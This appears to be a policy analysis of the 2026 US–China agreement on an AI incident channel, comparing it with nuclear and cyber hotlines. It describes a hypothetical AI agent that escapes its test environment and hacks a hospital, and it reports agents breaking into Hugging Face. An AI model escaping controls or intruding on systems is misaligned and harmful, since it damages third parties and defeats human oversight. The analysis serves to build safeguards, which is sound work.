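# The Design of US–China AI Incident Notification Channels

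## What the United States and China have agreed

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a bilateral channel for incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI). Each government mentioned the agreement in one sentence of its account of President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that month. The two countries lead the world in AI, and the agreement is part of a halting diplomatic effort they began in 2023 to manage the technology's risks.

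A hypothetical case shows the purpose of such a channel. Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, a program that carries out long tasks on its own by running code and using other computers. The agent escapes its test environment, breaks into the servers of a Chinese hospital group, copies passwords and disables the booking system. Chinese engineers find an intrusion from American addresses, with stolen credentials and damage to the system. A hacking unit of the American state would leave much the same traces. The company may establish within a day that nobody ordered the intrusion, but the Chinese government cannot see the company's logs, and officials in Beijing have to decide how to respond while the booking system is still down. In a real incident in July 2026, a swarm of 700 OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to The Straits Times'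 *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*.

Washington could help a great deal by sending a message to identify the agent, explain that the company is shutting it down and tell the hospital's engineers how to lock it out. But a government that had launched the intrusion on purpose could send the same message.

An incident channel is a standing arrangement by which one government tells another about a serious AI malfunction, accident or unexpected model behaviour. A notice is a single message sent through the channel about one incident. A hotline is a line for urgent contact between leaders or commanders, who may discuss whatever they like and have no duty to report anything. Leaders can use a hotline without agreeing beforehand what to discuss, but the officials at either end of an incident channel have to know which events to report and what to write. Berkowitz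 (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that some commentators have likened the planned channel to the "red telephone" of the Cold War, but this difference limits the comparison.

A dialogue is a series of scheduled meetings at which officials discuss risks and procedures. They can use it to draft the rules for a channel or to review an incident long after it happened, but a meeting in November would come too late to help a hospital whose servers failed in August. The September agreement covers both a dialogue and a channel, and it is easy to mistake progress on the dialogue for progress on the channel.

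### From Woodside to Manhattan

Official contact on AI goes back to November 2023, when President Joe Biden and Xi met at Woodside, California, and agreed that their governments should hold talks on its risks. The delegations met in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the meeting dealt with military applications of AI and was "a mismatch". Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra, a White House special assistant, and Seth Center of the State Department, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign-policy officials. Experts who want to compare how systems fail will make little progress with officials who have come to state a position. An alert line connecting an engineer to a diplomat would have the same problem, with less time to resolve it.

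Biden and Xi met again in Lima in November 2024 and affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement covered only this narrow matter and set up no office or procedure. It mattered to the later talks mainly as a precedent, because it showed that the two leaders could endorse the same statement about AI.

The subject returned under President Donald Trump at the Beijing summit of May 2026. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who has since led on it for the American side, described a rather different project at that point. *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models* (Lawder, 2026) reported him saying that the two delegations would set up a protocol of best practices to keep "non-state bad actors" from exploiting the most powerful models. He was concerned about criminals and terrorists getting hold of the technology, a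 danger that threatens both governments without embarrassing either. He also called it "of utmost importance" that the United States keep its lead.

Beijing's confirmation was vaguer. Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026) quoted foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying on 19 May that the leaders had held constructive exchanges on AI and agreed that their governments would talk about it. South China Morning Post (2026) described this as a formal dialogue on AI governance, but The Straits Times reported that the two sides did not formalise anything at the time.

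Relations over AI then got worse. On 8 September three US agencies, including the National Security Agency, accused six Chinese firms of "malicious campaigns" of distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware of the campaigns, and Beijing called the charge groundless. The Straits Times also noted that a summer of AI-driven cybersecurity incidents had made calls for common safety standards more urgent. The proposal for an alert system came less than two weeks after the agencies' accusation.

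Bessent made that proposal on Sunday 20 September, four days before Xi was due at the White House. He and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, met Vice Premier He Lifeng and the trade negotiator Li Chenggang at JPMorgan's Manhattan headquarters. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that, under the proposal, each government would notify the other of AI incidents serious enough to qualify as national security events. Bessent presented it as a means of communication, not a treaty, and as a step "from opaque to more transparency". Greer said the talks did not cover export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment, the subject Beijing has most consistently wanted to reopen.

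The Chinese side did not publicly address the proposal that day. Li called the talks "not bad" and confirmed that AI had come up. A Xinhua readout listed AI-related issues alongside trade and investment but did not mention notification. Bessent did not explain how the system would work.

Analysts disagreed about whether such a system needs trust before it can work. George Chen of The Asia Group, an advisory firm, told The Straits Times that substance would come "only after mutual trust is built". Sun Chenghao, a research fellow at Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, thought the mechanism did not have to wait for strategic trust, because it rests on an admission that both countries are vulnerable. He wanted designated points of contact, a classification of incidents and emergency procedures, so that each side could clarify facts and intentions early in a crisis.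 Sun's view is more convincing for setting up the system, since two governments that suspect each other can still exchange telephone numbers and agree on a form. But trust, as Chen argued, matters once one side receives a notice and has to decide whether to believe it.

### The texts of 25 and 26 September

The United States and China published separate lists of what they had agreed at the summit. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on Friday 25 September, Washington time, and Xinhua published *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) on Saturday, with AI as the seventh item. A few hours before the White House list came out, *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Security and Technology, had described the summit as ending without a formal AI agreement. The separate lists are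 largely consistent with that description.

Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) reprinted the American wording, and Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the sentences on the dialogue and the channel in full. The clauses on AI appear side by side below.

| Clause | The White House | Xinhua |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the technology | The leaders "agreed to use the term 'super intelligence' rather than 'artificial intelligence'" | No clause on terminology; "AI" throughout |
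| Dialogue | The two countries "established the U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | The two sides "agree on the establishment of the China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose of the dialogue | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to SI" | To exchange views on "risks and benefits related to AI" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Channel | The countries "agreed to establish a bilateral communication channel for SI incidents" | The countries "agree to establish a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents" |

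The sentence on the channel is the same in both lists apart from one letter and a tense. Negotiators must have agreed on it together, which is some progress after Beijing's silence five days earlier, but the sentence only promises to create the channel later. The American text goes further on the dialogue and treats it as already established, in line with what Bessent had told reporters on 20 September. The dates also differ slightly, since the American wording would have allowed a session in October, while the Chinese wording specifies the month. Yonhap took the date to refer to the meeting that Trump and Xi planned for November at the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen.

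The most visible of these differences is the disagreement over the name. Trump has ordered that American documents use "super intelligence", or SI, because in his view the word "artificial" makes the intelligence sound fake. The White House wrote that both leaders had accepted the term, while Xinhua omitted that clause and kept "AI". Researchers usually use "superintelligence" to mean a system far more capable than humans. Very few incidents would qualify under that definition, but the administration clearly uses SI to mean the whole field. The fact sheet applies the term to "the applicable emerging technologies", and nobody has explained which technologies are applicable. A government that wanted to hide an embarrassing failure could therefore argue that the phrase doesn't cover an ordinary customer-service model or a factory control system. A one-line definition in a later document would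 remove the ambiguity, and each side could keep using its own term.

After its eight points, Xinhua added that the two armed forces are to finish a memorandum "as soon as possible" on preventing crises and communicating during them. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported both the AI channel and the military work as results of the same summit. They are separate undertakings, and neither list specifies how the two countries would handle an incident that falls under both, such as the failure of an AI system aboard a warship.

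### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

The channel was still discussed as a future plan through the autumn. On 3 October, *U.S. to propose emergency AI notification system with China* (Brown, 2026) described it as a proposal the United States had yet to make, perhaps because Bessent had given the interview for the article before the summit.

On 10 November, Bessent told the National Committee on U.S.-China Relations in New York that the dialogue should guard against shared risks and "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems". The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command of the technology. He also said they had agreed to establish a direct channel for alerts about serious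 incidents. Newsroom America's *Bessent Says US Wants to 'De-Risk, Not Decouple' From China* (2026) summarized the channel as a way for either nation to "promptly alert the other to serious incidents involving its models". Seven weeks after the summit, the American official closest to the project was still describing a planned channel, though he gave slightly more detail about how it would be used.

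Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, three days after the US Commerce Department had restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, over Chinese objections. The written record of what they agreed on AI is thin. Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper drawing on Xinhua's report, reported that Xi told Trump both countries should strengthen communication and coordination against AI's safety risks and ensure that AI always remains under human control. The account contains no reply from Trump on AI and no joint commitment. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) adds that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan on "strategic stability", the general formula for the relationship, but does not link the plan to AI.

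The larger claims all come from Americans speaking after the talks. On 20 November Bessent told CNBC that the two presidents had agreed on human involvement in military decisions. VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement released after the talks includes such an agreement. Bessent's wording was also imprecise. As transcribed in Frudd (2026), *Trump And Xi Agreed AI ‘Should Not Be Allowed To Be Autonomous’*, it calls for humans to take part in "any military decisions" that the technology makes but bans autonomy only in "major military actions", and he defined neither phrase. Taken literally, the first would cover every automated air-defence system, while the second might exclude most of them. The Lima statement of 2024 was much narrower, but both governments had endorsed it.

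On the same day, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi would introduce "joint guardrails". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026), a report by the US broadcaster NPR, called this a significant change for a president who had held that regulation would help China catch up. It found no details of what the guardrails would be, when negotiations would start or how the rules would apply. Trump spoke to Fox News of "moderate regulations for safety purposes", provided they did not destroy trillions of dollars of value. He has also said that the United States opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology. Xi's published remarks about communication and human control are compatible with some kind of guardrails but do not confirm them. The two men probably had a friendly conversation about AI safety, and Trump seems to have come away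 willing to do more than before.

Bessent also told CNBC that "any SI-based attack that you see" comes from foreign models, most of them Chinese, and that American laboratories are the best defence against them. The first claim was wrong, because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face four months earlier. Still, the remark gives some idea of how Washington might receive a Chinese notice about an accident.

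It is unclear whether the dialogue held its November session. Global Times, VOA and NPR reported what the leaders said in Shenzhen but did not mention a separate meeting of officials, and the two governments may have counted the leaders' conversation as the promised exchange. Military contacts are better documented. The two defence departments' working group on crisis communication held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and naval officers met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters at sea and in the air. Yet the memorandum that Xinhua had announced in September was still unfinished on 3 December, when The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) attributed the delay partly to differing views within the US administration. An AI channel with no publicly named working group is unlikely to move faster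 than an established working group that already has a draft.

The next news may come at the fourth Trump–Xi meeting of the year, at the G20 summit in Miami. CNA's *US, China to set up 'communication channel' for AI incidents* reported in September that both leaders had confirmed the meeting for December. As of 3 December, it was still days away.

### What remains undefined

The trigger, meaning the condition that would oblige a government to send a notice, has changed twice. On 20 September Bessent proposed counting an incident if its consequences amount to a national security event. The texts of 25 and 26 September dropped that test and referred only to "incidents". By 10 November the incidents had to be "serious" and involve a nation's own models, which made the model's origin relevant. In the hospital case, the choice of wording could determine whether Washington sends a notice. Under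 Bessent's test, US officials could decide that a broken booking system in a Chinese city is not a national security event and stay silent. The November wording would give them a reason to send a notice, because the failure would be a serious incident involving an American model. However, that wording does not settle whether a model still belongs to a nation once its maker has released it for anyone to download.

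Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council's Global China Hub told VOA that there is still a lack of concrete scenarios for how AI errors could start, escalate or prolong a war. "We should do this homework before paying a terrible price," he said. Officials cannot write a good trigger for notification until they have described to one another the events it should cover.

Neither text names the people who would staff the channel or specifies whether the contact points would be civilian or military. Economic officials have handled the negotiations, Bessent for the United States and He Lifeng for China, but a treasury or a vice premier's office would not necessarily be the one to receive technical alerts at any hour. The White House's cyber director would be a plausible recipient on the American side. Trump had replaced the holder of that post by late November, after a series of technology outages.

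The only guidance on timing is the word "promptly" in Bessent's speech. That could mean an hour or a week after discovery, and the difference would determine whether the Chinese hospital was warned before the damage or told about the cause afterwards. Counting from discovery is also a problem, because a company may take days to realise that its agent caused the damage, and longer to tell its government.

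There is also no published duty to answer. A "communication channel" could let each side send messages without guaranteeing a reply. This concern has a precedent in 1999, when US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts after American planes had bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Manoj Harjani of the S. Rajaratnam School of International Studies in Singapore thought both countries could easily set up the mechanism and doubted only whether they would use it effectively. Even the duty to send alerts is uncertain, because Bessent said that either nation can use the channel to alert the other, but not that it must.

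The published texts leave out companies altogether, as The Straits Times pointed out in September. This is odd, because firms such as Anthropic in the United States and Moonshot AI in China build and run the models and will usually know of a malfunction before any official does. The American side seems to have considered involving them. Stanciuc cites a report by the Japanese newspaper Nikkei that Washington meant to ask laboratories in both countries to share information about threats, but the texts include nothing of the kind. As they stand, a president could promise to notify the other side of every serious incident he knows of, and keep that promise, while knowing of very few.

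## How older accident-notification systems work

Since the Cold War, governments have promised to warn one another about dangerous accidents, mostly nuclear ones. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a direct line in 1963, decided in 1971 which nuclear incidents to report, and in 1988 opened permanently staffed offices to exchange routine notices. After the Chernobyl disaster of 1986, a much larger group of countries adopted a convention on reactor accidents. The people who drafted these agreements had to settle questions that Washington and Beijing have left open, such as which events count, how fast a government must report them and whether anyone has to answer.

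### The direct link of 1963

During the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962, the US government took nearly 12 hours to receive and decode Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev's first settlement offer, a 3,000-word message. By the time the White House had written a reply, the Soviets had sent a second, tougher message. According to Electrospaces (2012), a blog on communications security, both leaders eventually communicated through the media because it was quicker.

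In June 1963, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on a faster way to communicate. Their agreement, which the Federation of American Scientists hosts online as *Memorandum of Understanding Regarding the Establishment of a Direct Communications Link* (1963), set up a link for "use in time of emergency". Each government had to keep its end working continuously and deliver any message promptly to its head of government. The link carried text, although it is popularly remembered as a red telephone. Atomic Archive's *Hot Line Agreement* (1963) lists the equipment: teletype machines, which print text sent over a wire, at both ends; a telegraph circuit through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki; and a backup radio circuit through Tangier.

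The negotiators did not explain in the memorandum why they chose text over voice, but the language rule suggests a reason. Moscow transmitted in Russian and Washington in English, so each leader could choose his words in his own language, and the other side's translators could go back to the original if a phrase seemed doubtful. A telephone call would have depended on interpreters working at the speed of speech. Text also leaves both governments with the same record. The two governments later added fax machines to send maps, charts and drawings, as The Aerospace Corporation's *Agreement to Expand the U.S.-USSR Direct Communications Link* (1984) describes. The case for text is even stronger with an AI incident, because a list of network addresses would be hard to take down over the telephone.

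The two sides also encrypted their messages without revealing secrets to each other. Each prepared the tapes needed to decode its own messages and gave them to the other's embassy in its own capital. The arrangement was only a hotline, with no duty to report or reply.

### Reporting a nuclear accident before anyone can explain it

The duty to report came eight years later. Alongside the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, a working group of American and Soviet officials considered how to prevent misunderstandings after a nuclear incident, whether it came from a technical fault, a human mistake or an unauthorised act. Their work led to the U.S. Department of State's *Agreement on Measures to Reduce the Risk of Outbreak of Nuclear War* (1971), which requires notice of three kinds of event:

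- **Weapon accidents.** Each country must notify the other immediately of any "accidental, unauthorized or any other unexplained incident" that involves a possible nuclear detonation and could create a risk of nuclear war. The country that owns the weapon must also try at once to destroy it or render it harmless.
- **Unexplained alarms.** Each country must notify the other immediately if its missile warning systems detect unidentified objects, or if something appears to be interfering with those systems, where this could create a risk of war between them.
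- **Planned launches.** Each country must give advance notice of missile launches that will go beyond its own territory in the other's direction.

The word "unexplained" is the most useful one for an AI channel, because it means a government cannot delay a notice until it has finished investigating. If Washington and Beijing adopted the word, American officials in the hospital case would have to send a notice as soon as they knew an American agent was involved, even if the company did not know how it had escaped. The rule on alarms is also worth adopting, because it puts the duty on the country that sees the danger, which may not be the country that caused it. Under an equivalent rule for AI, Beijing would have to tell Washington about the intrusion, which might alert Washington to the runaway agent before the company noticed.

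The agreement's weak point is the condition about a risk of war. Each government judges for itself whether an accident meets this condition, and a government that has just lost control of a nuclear weapon has a strong incentive to decide that it does not. Bessent's national-security test for AI incidents has the same weakness.

Article 5 covers unexplained nuclear incidents that fall outside these rules. Each country undertakes to "reduce the possibility of its actions being misinterpreted by the other Party", and may send or request information if it believes that would help avert a war. The duty covers conduct as well as messages. For example, a government that has lost track of a warhead should probably not put its bombers on alert that day. In the hospital case, a similar duty would at least bar American intelligence services from using the passwords the agent had copied, because using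 them would turn a truthful accident report into a cover for espionage.

The agreement does not specify what a notice should contain. Either country may ask questions, but the other has no obligation to answer them. The two governments were to rely mainly on the direct link for urgent messages, which put reports of technical faults on the same line as messages between leaders.

### The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers

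A risk reduction centre is a permanently staffed government office that exchanges formatted notices with a foreign counterpart. The idea came from consultations between the Reagan administration and Congress, particularly Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner, and the United States and the Soviet Union signed an agreement to create two centres in September 1987. The Bureau of Arms Control, Verification and Compliance's *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (1987) contains the text and a short history. The centres opened on 1 April 1988, one in the State Department in Washington and the other in Moscow. The Russian Ministry of Defence now runs the Moscow centre.

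Most of what they send is routine. A notice of a missile test shows how the procedure works:

1. The government planning the test checks whether it is on the agreed list of events. The original list contained only missile launches covered by the 1971 agreement and by a 1972 agreement on incidents at sea.
2. Officials put the details into an agreed format. For a long-range ballistic missile these are the planned date, the launch area and the area of impact, and the notice must go out at least 24 hours ahead, according to Russian Life (2009).
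3. An operator contacts the other centre over the "orderwire", a secure text connection that the operators use to coordinate the transmission. A printer keeps a record of what they type.
4. The centre sends the notice in its own language, encrypted, and leaves the translation to the receiving centre.

The orderwire lets the sender check whether someone is ready at the other end, and presumably whether the page arrived. This acknowledgement is useful, but it comes from an operator and doesn't indicate how the other government will react. The agreement does not require a reply to a notice. The centres also have no role in managing a crisis, since their staff only pass messages on and negotiations happen elsewhere.

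This modest role makes the centres easier to staff. Each government may choose its own personnel, and the two sides have exchanged notices even though the American office is diplomatic and the Russian one is military. The mismatch between engineers and diplomats that spoiled the Geneva talks on AI in 2024 would matter less on a line like this, because operators can exchange completed forms without agreeing on anything.

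Staff who handle routine notices will also discover a broken terminal or an ambiguous form long before an emergency. Later treaties on intermediate-range missiles, strategic weapons, nuclear tests and military exercises gave the centres more notices to send, and representatives of the two centres were to meet at least once a year to discuss how the system was running. An AI channel for serious incidents only might go unused for a year and then be needed in the middle of the night by staff who have never used it.

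Two smaller provisions would also suit AI. Either side may send messages that are not on the list as a gesture of goodwill, so it can still warn of something the list did not anticipate. All messages are confidential unless both governments agree otherwise, which makes it less embarrassing to admit a failure, although this rule later caused problems.

### Chernobyl and the convention of 1986

A reactor at the Chernobyl power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government did not announce the accident until the evening of 28 April, after instruments at the Forsmark nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. By then, other European countries had lost two days in which they could have monitored food and milk or told people to take precautions.

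The members of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations' nuclear body, responded within months. The IAEA's *Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) records that they adopted the convention on 26 September and that it entered into force on 27 October, thirty days after three states had consented to it. The Centre for International Law's *1986 Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident* (1986) contains the full text.

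The trigger is a release of radioactive material, actual or likely, that has crossed or may cross a border and could matter for safety in another country. The duty falls on the state even if a private company runs the reactor, because the convention covers "persons or legal entities under its jurisdiction or control". The state then has to report in two stages. It must "forthwith" notify the countries that may be affected, as well as the IAEA, with the nature, time and exact location of the accident. It must then "promptly" supply whatever it knows about eight matters:

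- the time, place and nature of the accident
- the facility or activity involved
- the assumed or established cause, and how the accident is likely to develop
- the quantity, composition and height of the release, and its physical and chemical form
- weather and water conditions that will affect its spread
- the results of environmental monitoring
- protective measures taken or planned outside the site
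- how the release will probably behave over time

The drafters evidently expected early reports to be incomplete. A state only has to send the data "then available", may give an assumed cause, and must send updates until the emergency ends, so officials have no excuse for waiting until they have a full explanation. The convention also has the firmest duty to reply of any of these agreements. If an affected country asks for more information to limit the harm, the reporting state must respond promptly, "as far as is reasonably practicable". Each state must name a point of contact and keep it available continuously.

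The convention only partly covers military accidents. It applies to "any nuclear reactor wherever located", which on its face includes submarine reactors, but its list of facilities and activities does not include nuclear weapons. Under Article 3, states "may" report accidents outside the main rules, so a government that dropped a warhead and scattered plutonium could argue that it was not obliged to tell its neighbours. Negotiators on AI are likely to face the same pressure to leave out military systems. The boundary is harder to draw for AI because the armed forces may run the same model as a hospital.

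Enforcement is weak too. Two states in a dispute may go to arbitration or the International Court of Justice, but a state can opt out of both when it joins. The risk that neighbours' radiation monitors will detect an accident gives a government more reason to report it than the risk of legal action does.

### The cyber hotline and the 2016 election

Cyberattacks resemble AI incidents more than reactor accidents do, because the victim often sees the damage without knowing who caused it. The White House's *U.S.-Russian Cooperation on Information and Communications Technology Security* describes three measures that President Barack Obama and President Vladimir Putin announced in June 2013 to deal with this problem. The two countries' computer emergency response teams, the government offices that help defend networks, would regularly exchange technical data on malicious software that seemed to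 come from the other country's territory. The Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers would carry formal inquiries about "cybersecurity incidents of national concern", using staff already on duty around the clock. In a crisis, the White House cybersecurity coordinator could speak to the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council over a secure voice line.

Each government uses the centres to notify the other of planned missile tests, while the new cyber arrangement let a government that had suffered an attack ask the other what had happened. The American Foreign Policy Council, a Washington think tank, said the channel was created because it is hard to verify who is behind an attack. The usefulness of an inquiry depends on the answer, but the White House description did not include a duty to answer or a deadline for doing so.

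The United States first used the arrangement in 2016, after Russian hackers had stolen emails from the Democratic National Committee and probed state election systems. The Senate Select Committee on Intelligence's *Russian Active Measures Campaigns and Interference in the 2016 U.S. Election* gives the most detailed account, though parts of it remain classified. American officials had already complained to Moscow by other means, and the Russians had denied everything. CIA Director John Brennan warned the head of Russia's Federal Security Service in August, Obama confronted Putin at a summit in China in September, and National Security Adviser Susan Rice gave the Russian ambassador a written message on 7 October.

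Washington sent the message through the centres on 31 October, eight days before the vote. NBC Philadelphia quoted part of it: "International law, including the law for armed conflict, applies to actions in cyberspace." In the next sentence, Washington promised to hold Russia to those standards. Rice told the Senate committee that she did not regard using the channel as an escalation. Russian officials had often objected that Washington did not raise matters through the standard official channels, and sending the message through the centres removed that objection.

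Each side then sent four messages, and the committee found substantive information in only three of the eight. The United States sent technical details of the hacking. Russia denied any connection with the hacking and said it had been a victim of some of the same activity.

The two governments give different accounts of the exchange. Oleg Khramov, the deputy secretary of Russia's Security Council, called the first American message a "vaguely-worded" document that repeated media reports. In The Moscow Times' *Russia Reveals US Appeals for Help in Election Hacking Investigation* (2017), he said that a second message, with specific internet addresses, arrived only in early 2017, and that Russia gave "exhaustive answers" which Washington never followed up. The last claim is hard to believe given the committee's description of the replies. His complaint about the first message is more plausible,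 because a senior US intelligence official made a similar one. Emptywheel's *Now the Spooks Are Leaking Criticism of Obama's Sole Use* (2016) quotes the official, who told NBC News that the message was "muddled" and gave no clear warning of the consequences.

The date of the technical evidence is also in dispute. *Sources*, a Bloomberg report carried by the Connecticut newspaper The Day in June 2017, cites two people who said the White House offered detailed documents in October. They said Russia asked for more information and promised to look into the matter, but the hacking continued. If Khramov's date is right, the addresses reached Moscow after the election, too late to help protect it.

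It is unclear whether the warnings had any effect. Obama's officials told the Senate committee that Russia did little or nothing more after receiving them. Using later evidence, the committee found that Russian hackers kept penetrating state voting infrastructure through election day, and concluded that the warnings "may or may not have tempered" Moscow's activity. Russia did not disrupt the vote itself. A former official told Bloomberg that this was probably because the hackers had not mastered voting systems spread over more than 7,000 local jurisdictions. Since Obama had already warned Putin face to face, a message through the centres is unlikely to have made the difference.

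In this exchange, the line worked, the warning reached the right government in writing, and Moscow had to put its denial on record. But nothing in the procedure helped either side test that denial. Russia could claim to be a fellow victim at no risk, and the Americans couldn't tell from a request for more information whether Russia was investigating or trying to learn what they had found out.

Three years later, the confidentiality rule became part of the argument. In Washington in December 2019, Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov said that the correspondence from October 2016 to November 2017 would clear Russia and that the United States was blocking its release (The Moscow Times, 2019). Secretary of State Mike Pompeo replied that his government would publish what it thought appropriate, according to Good Morning America. When both governments must consent to publication, either can safely claim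 that the secret record proves it right.

### What another country can check for itself

The main terms of each system are as follows.

| System | Trigger | Sender | Deadline | Content | Duty to reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct link, 1963 | An emergency, undefined | Either head of government | None for sending; prompt delivery on receipt | Free text | None |
| Accidents agreement, 1971 | Possible nuclear detonation or unexplained alarm that could lead to nuclear war; planned launches towards the other country | The country with the weapon, the alarm or the launch plan | Immediately; in advance for launches | Not specified | None, though either side may ask questions |
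| Convention on nuclear accidents, 1986 | Radioactive release that may cross a border and affect safety there | The state with jurisdiction over the facility | "Forthwith", with details "promptly" | Eight fields, then updates | Prompt answers to affected states, where practicable |
| Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, 1987 | Events on an agreed list, mainly missile launches at first | The government planning the event | At least 24 hours ahead for long-range ballistic missiles | Agreed format | None |
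| Cyber inquiries through the centres, 2013 | Cyber incidents of national concern | The government making the inquiry | None stated | Not specified | None stated |

The launch notices work well largely because a missile launch is hard to hide. Both countries have satellites that detect the heat of a rocket engine, so each can compare a notice with its own observations. A missile that rises from the declared area on the declared day and heads for the declared point of impact is almost certainly the announced test. Over the years, each government also builds a record of the other's honesty. An AI channel could carry advance notices of planned events, such as large tests of hacking agents, but the other country usually could not check whether a test had taken place or had stayed within its announced limits.

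The 1986 nuclear accident convention depends just as heavily on outside detection. It applies to radioactive releases that cross a border, which other countries can measure. They can compare the reported quantity and composition of the fallout with their own samples and estimate when it escaped, which helps them judge whether the responsible country gave notice "forthwith", as the convention requires. After the Chernobyl accident in 1986, other countries detected the fallout, which revealed that Moscow had kept quiet for two days. If an AI company's agent damages a foreign network, outsiders may be able to date the damage, but they cannot tell when the company found out about it.

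Fallout is also better evidence of source and intent than computer logs are. It can be traced to a reactor, and no government would destroy its own reactor to harm its neighbours, so there is little doubt that the release was unintended. The Chinese hospital's engineers could recover every command the agent ran and still not know whether anyone in Washington had ordered its actions.

Some nuclear incidents are also invisible from outside. Everybody would notice a detonation, but a launch crew's failed attempt to fire a missile without orders might leave nothing for satellites to detect. An AI model that evades its controls but never gets outside a company's data centre could be similarly hard to detect. A rule requiring governments to report such near misses would depend entirely on their willingness to comply.

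The other parts of these systems do not depend on sensors. Washington and Beijing could copy the continuously staffed contact points, the agreed forms, the messages in the sender's own language and the early notice with a provisional cause almost unchanged. They would have even more use for the convention's duty to answer questions, because a country that cannot measure an accident itself has to ask the other country about it.

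## Why earlier US–China hotlines went unanswered

The United States and China set up their first emergency line in 1998 and have added others since. When American officials have tried to talk during a crisis, their Chinese counterparts have usually refused, ignored them or taken days to respond. The reasons matter for an AI channel because better procedures would solve only some of the problems.

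### The lines and their rules

Four arrangements existed before the AI agreement of 2026.

| Arrangement | Start | Who talks | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Presidential link | 1998 | The two presidents | Urgent conversation on any subject |
| Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | 1998 | Military officers, at scheduled meetings | Safety of ships and aircraft that meet at sea |
| Defense Telephone Link | 2008 | Defence ministers and senior commanders | Military crises and routine calls |
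| Cybercrime hotline | Agreed in 2015, set up in 2016 | Law-enforcement and security officials | Cybercrime and related matters |

Freeman and McFarland (2026), in *Seatbelts for Speeders*, trace the presidential link to talks that began after the 1996 confrontation over Taiwan. President Bill Clinton said the link would make it easier for him and President Jiang Zemin "to confer at a moment's notice". The maritime agreement provides for meetings, so it was never meant to carry urgent messages. Kan (2014), in *U.S.-China Military Contacts*, a report for the US Congress, found that the two sides needed eight years of talks before their first joint exercise under the agreement, a search-and-rescue drill in 2006.

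The Defense Telephone Link took almost as long. Kan dates the first staff discussions to 2003, but the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, gave no positive signal until 2007, and the two sides signed in February 2008. *Gates Tests Phone Connection with China* (Baker, 2008) describes a short test call that April, in which Defense Secretary Robert Gates congratulated China's defence minister on his promotion. In March 2009, Chinese ships harassed American surveillance ships at sea, and Gates told reporters that he had not used the line. According to Kan, the PLA did not agree to put it to real use until 2011. Officials later used it regularly, but Pacific Forum (2022), a research institute, noted that they did so only for routine business.

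The working rules for a crisis call are public. The Department of Defense's *Military Crisis Notification Mechanism for Use of the Defense Telephone Link* (2015) sets out the procedure:

1. The side that wants a call sends a written proposal with the names and titles of both speakers, the reason, a preferred time and an alternative.
2. It normally gives 48 hours' notice. During a crisis it may ask for a call without notice.
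3. The other side should reply in writing within 24 hours, and may say yes or no.
4. If the person requested is unavailable during a crisis, either side may propose a stand-in.
5. The call should preferably take place within 48 hours of the proposal, on an unsecured line if the link is down.

Karson and Koh, in *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents*, cite the 48 hours' notice as a reason to build a separate line for AI, but they leave out the exception for crises. Even under that exception, if the American defence secretary asked at noon on Monday for a call about the hospital, his Chinese counterpart could refuse at noon on Tuesday without breaking the rules. The whole mechanism is also voluntary.

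Of the earlier hotlines, the cybercrime hotline is the closest in subject to an AI channel, but it is also the least documented. *Avoiding the Abyss* (Swaine, 2024) lists high-level talks on cybercrime in 2015 and 2016 and a successor dialogue in 2017, but nothing later. Freeman and McFarland mention the hotline's creation but give no example of its use in their account of later crises.

### Four crises

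On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade. Clinton wanted to tell Jiang that the bombing was a mistake and to get help with the crowds who were throwing rocks at the American embassy in Beijing and had trapped the ambassador inside. The Los Angeles Times (1999), which covered the crisis that week, reported that "the hotline went unused" because American suggestions for a conversation got nowhere. Chinese officials therefore probably turned down the call before anyone placed it. This version is more reliable than later accounts, in which Karson and Koh write that calls on the presidential hotline went unanswered and the British magazine Geographical says Clinton rang to apologise without success.

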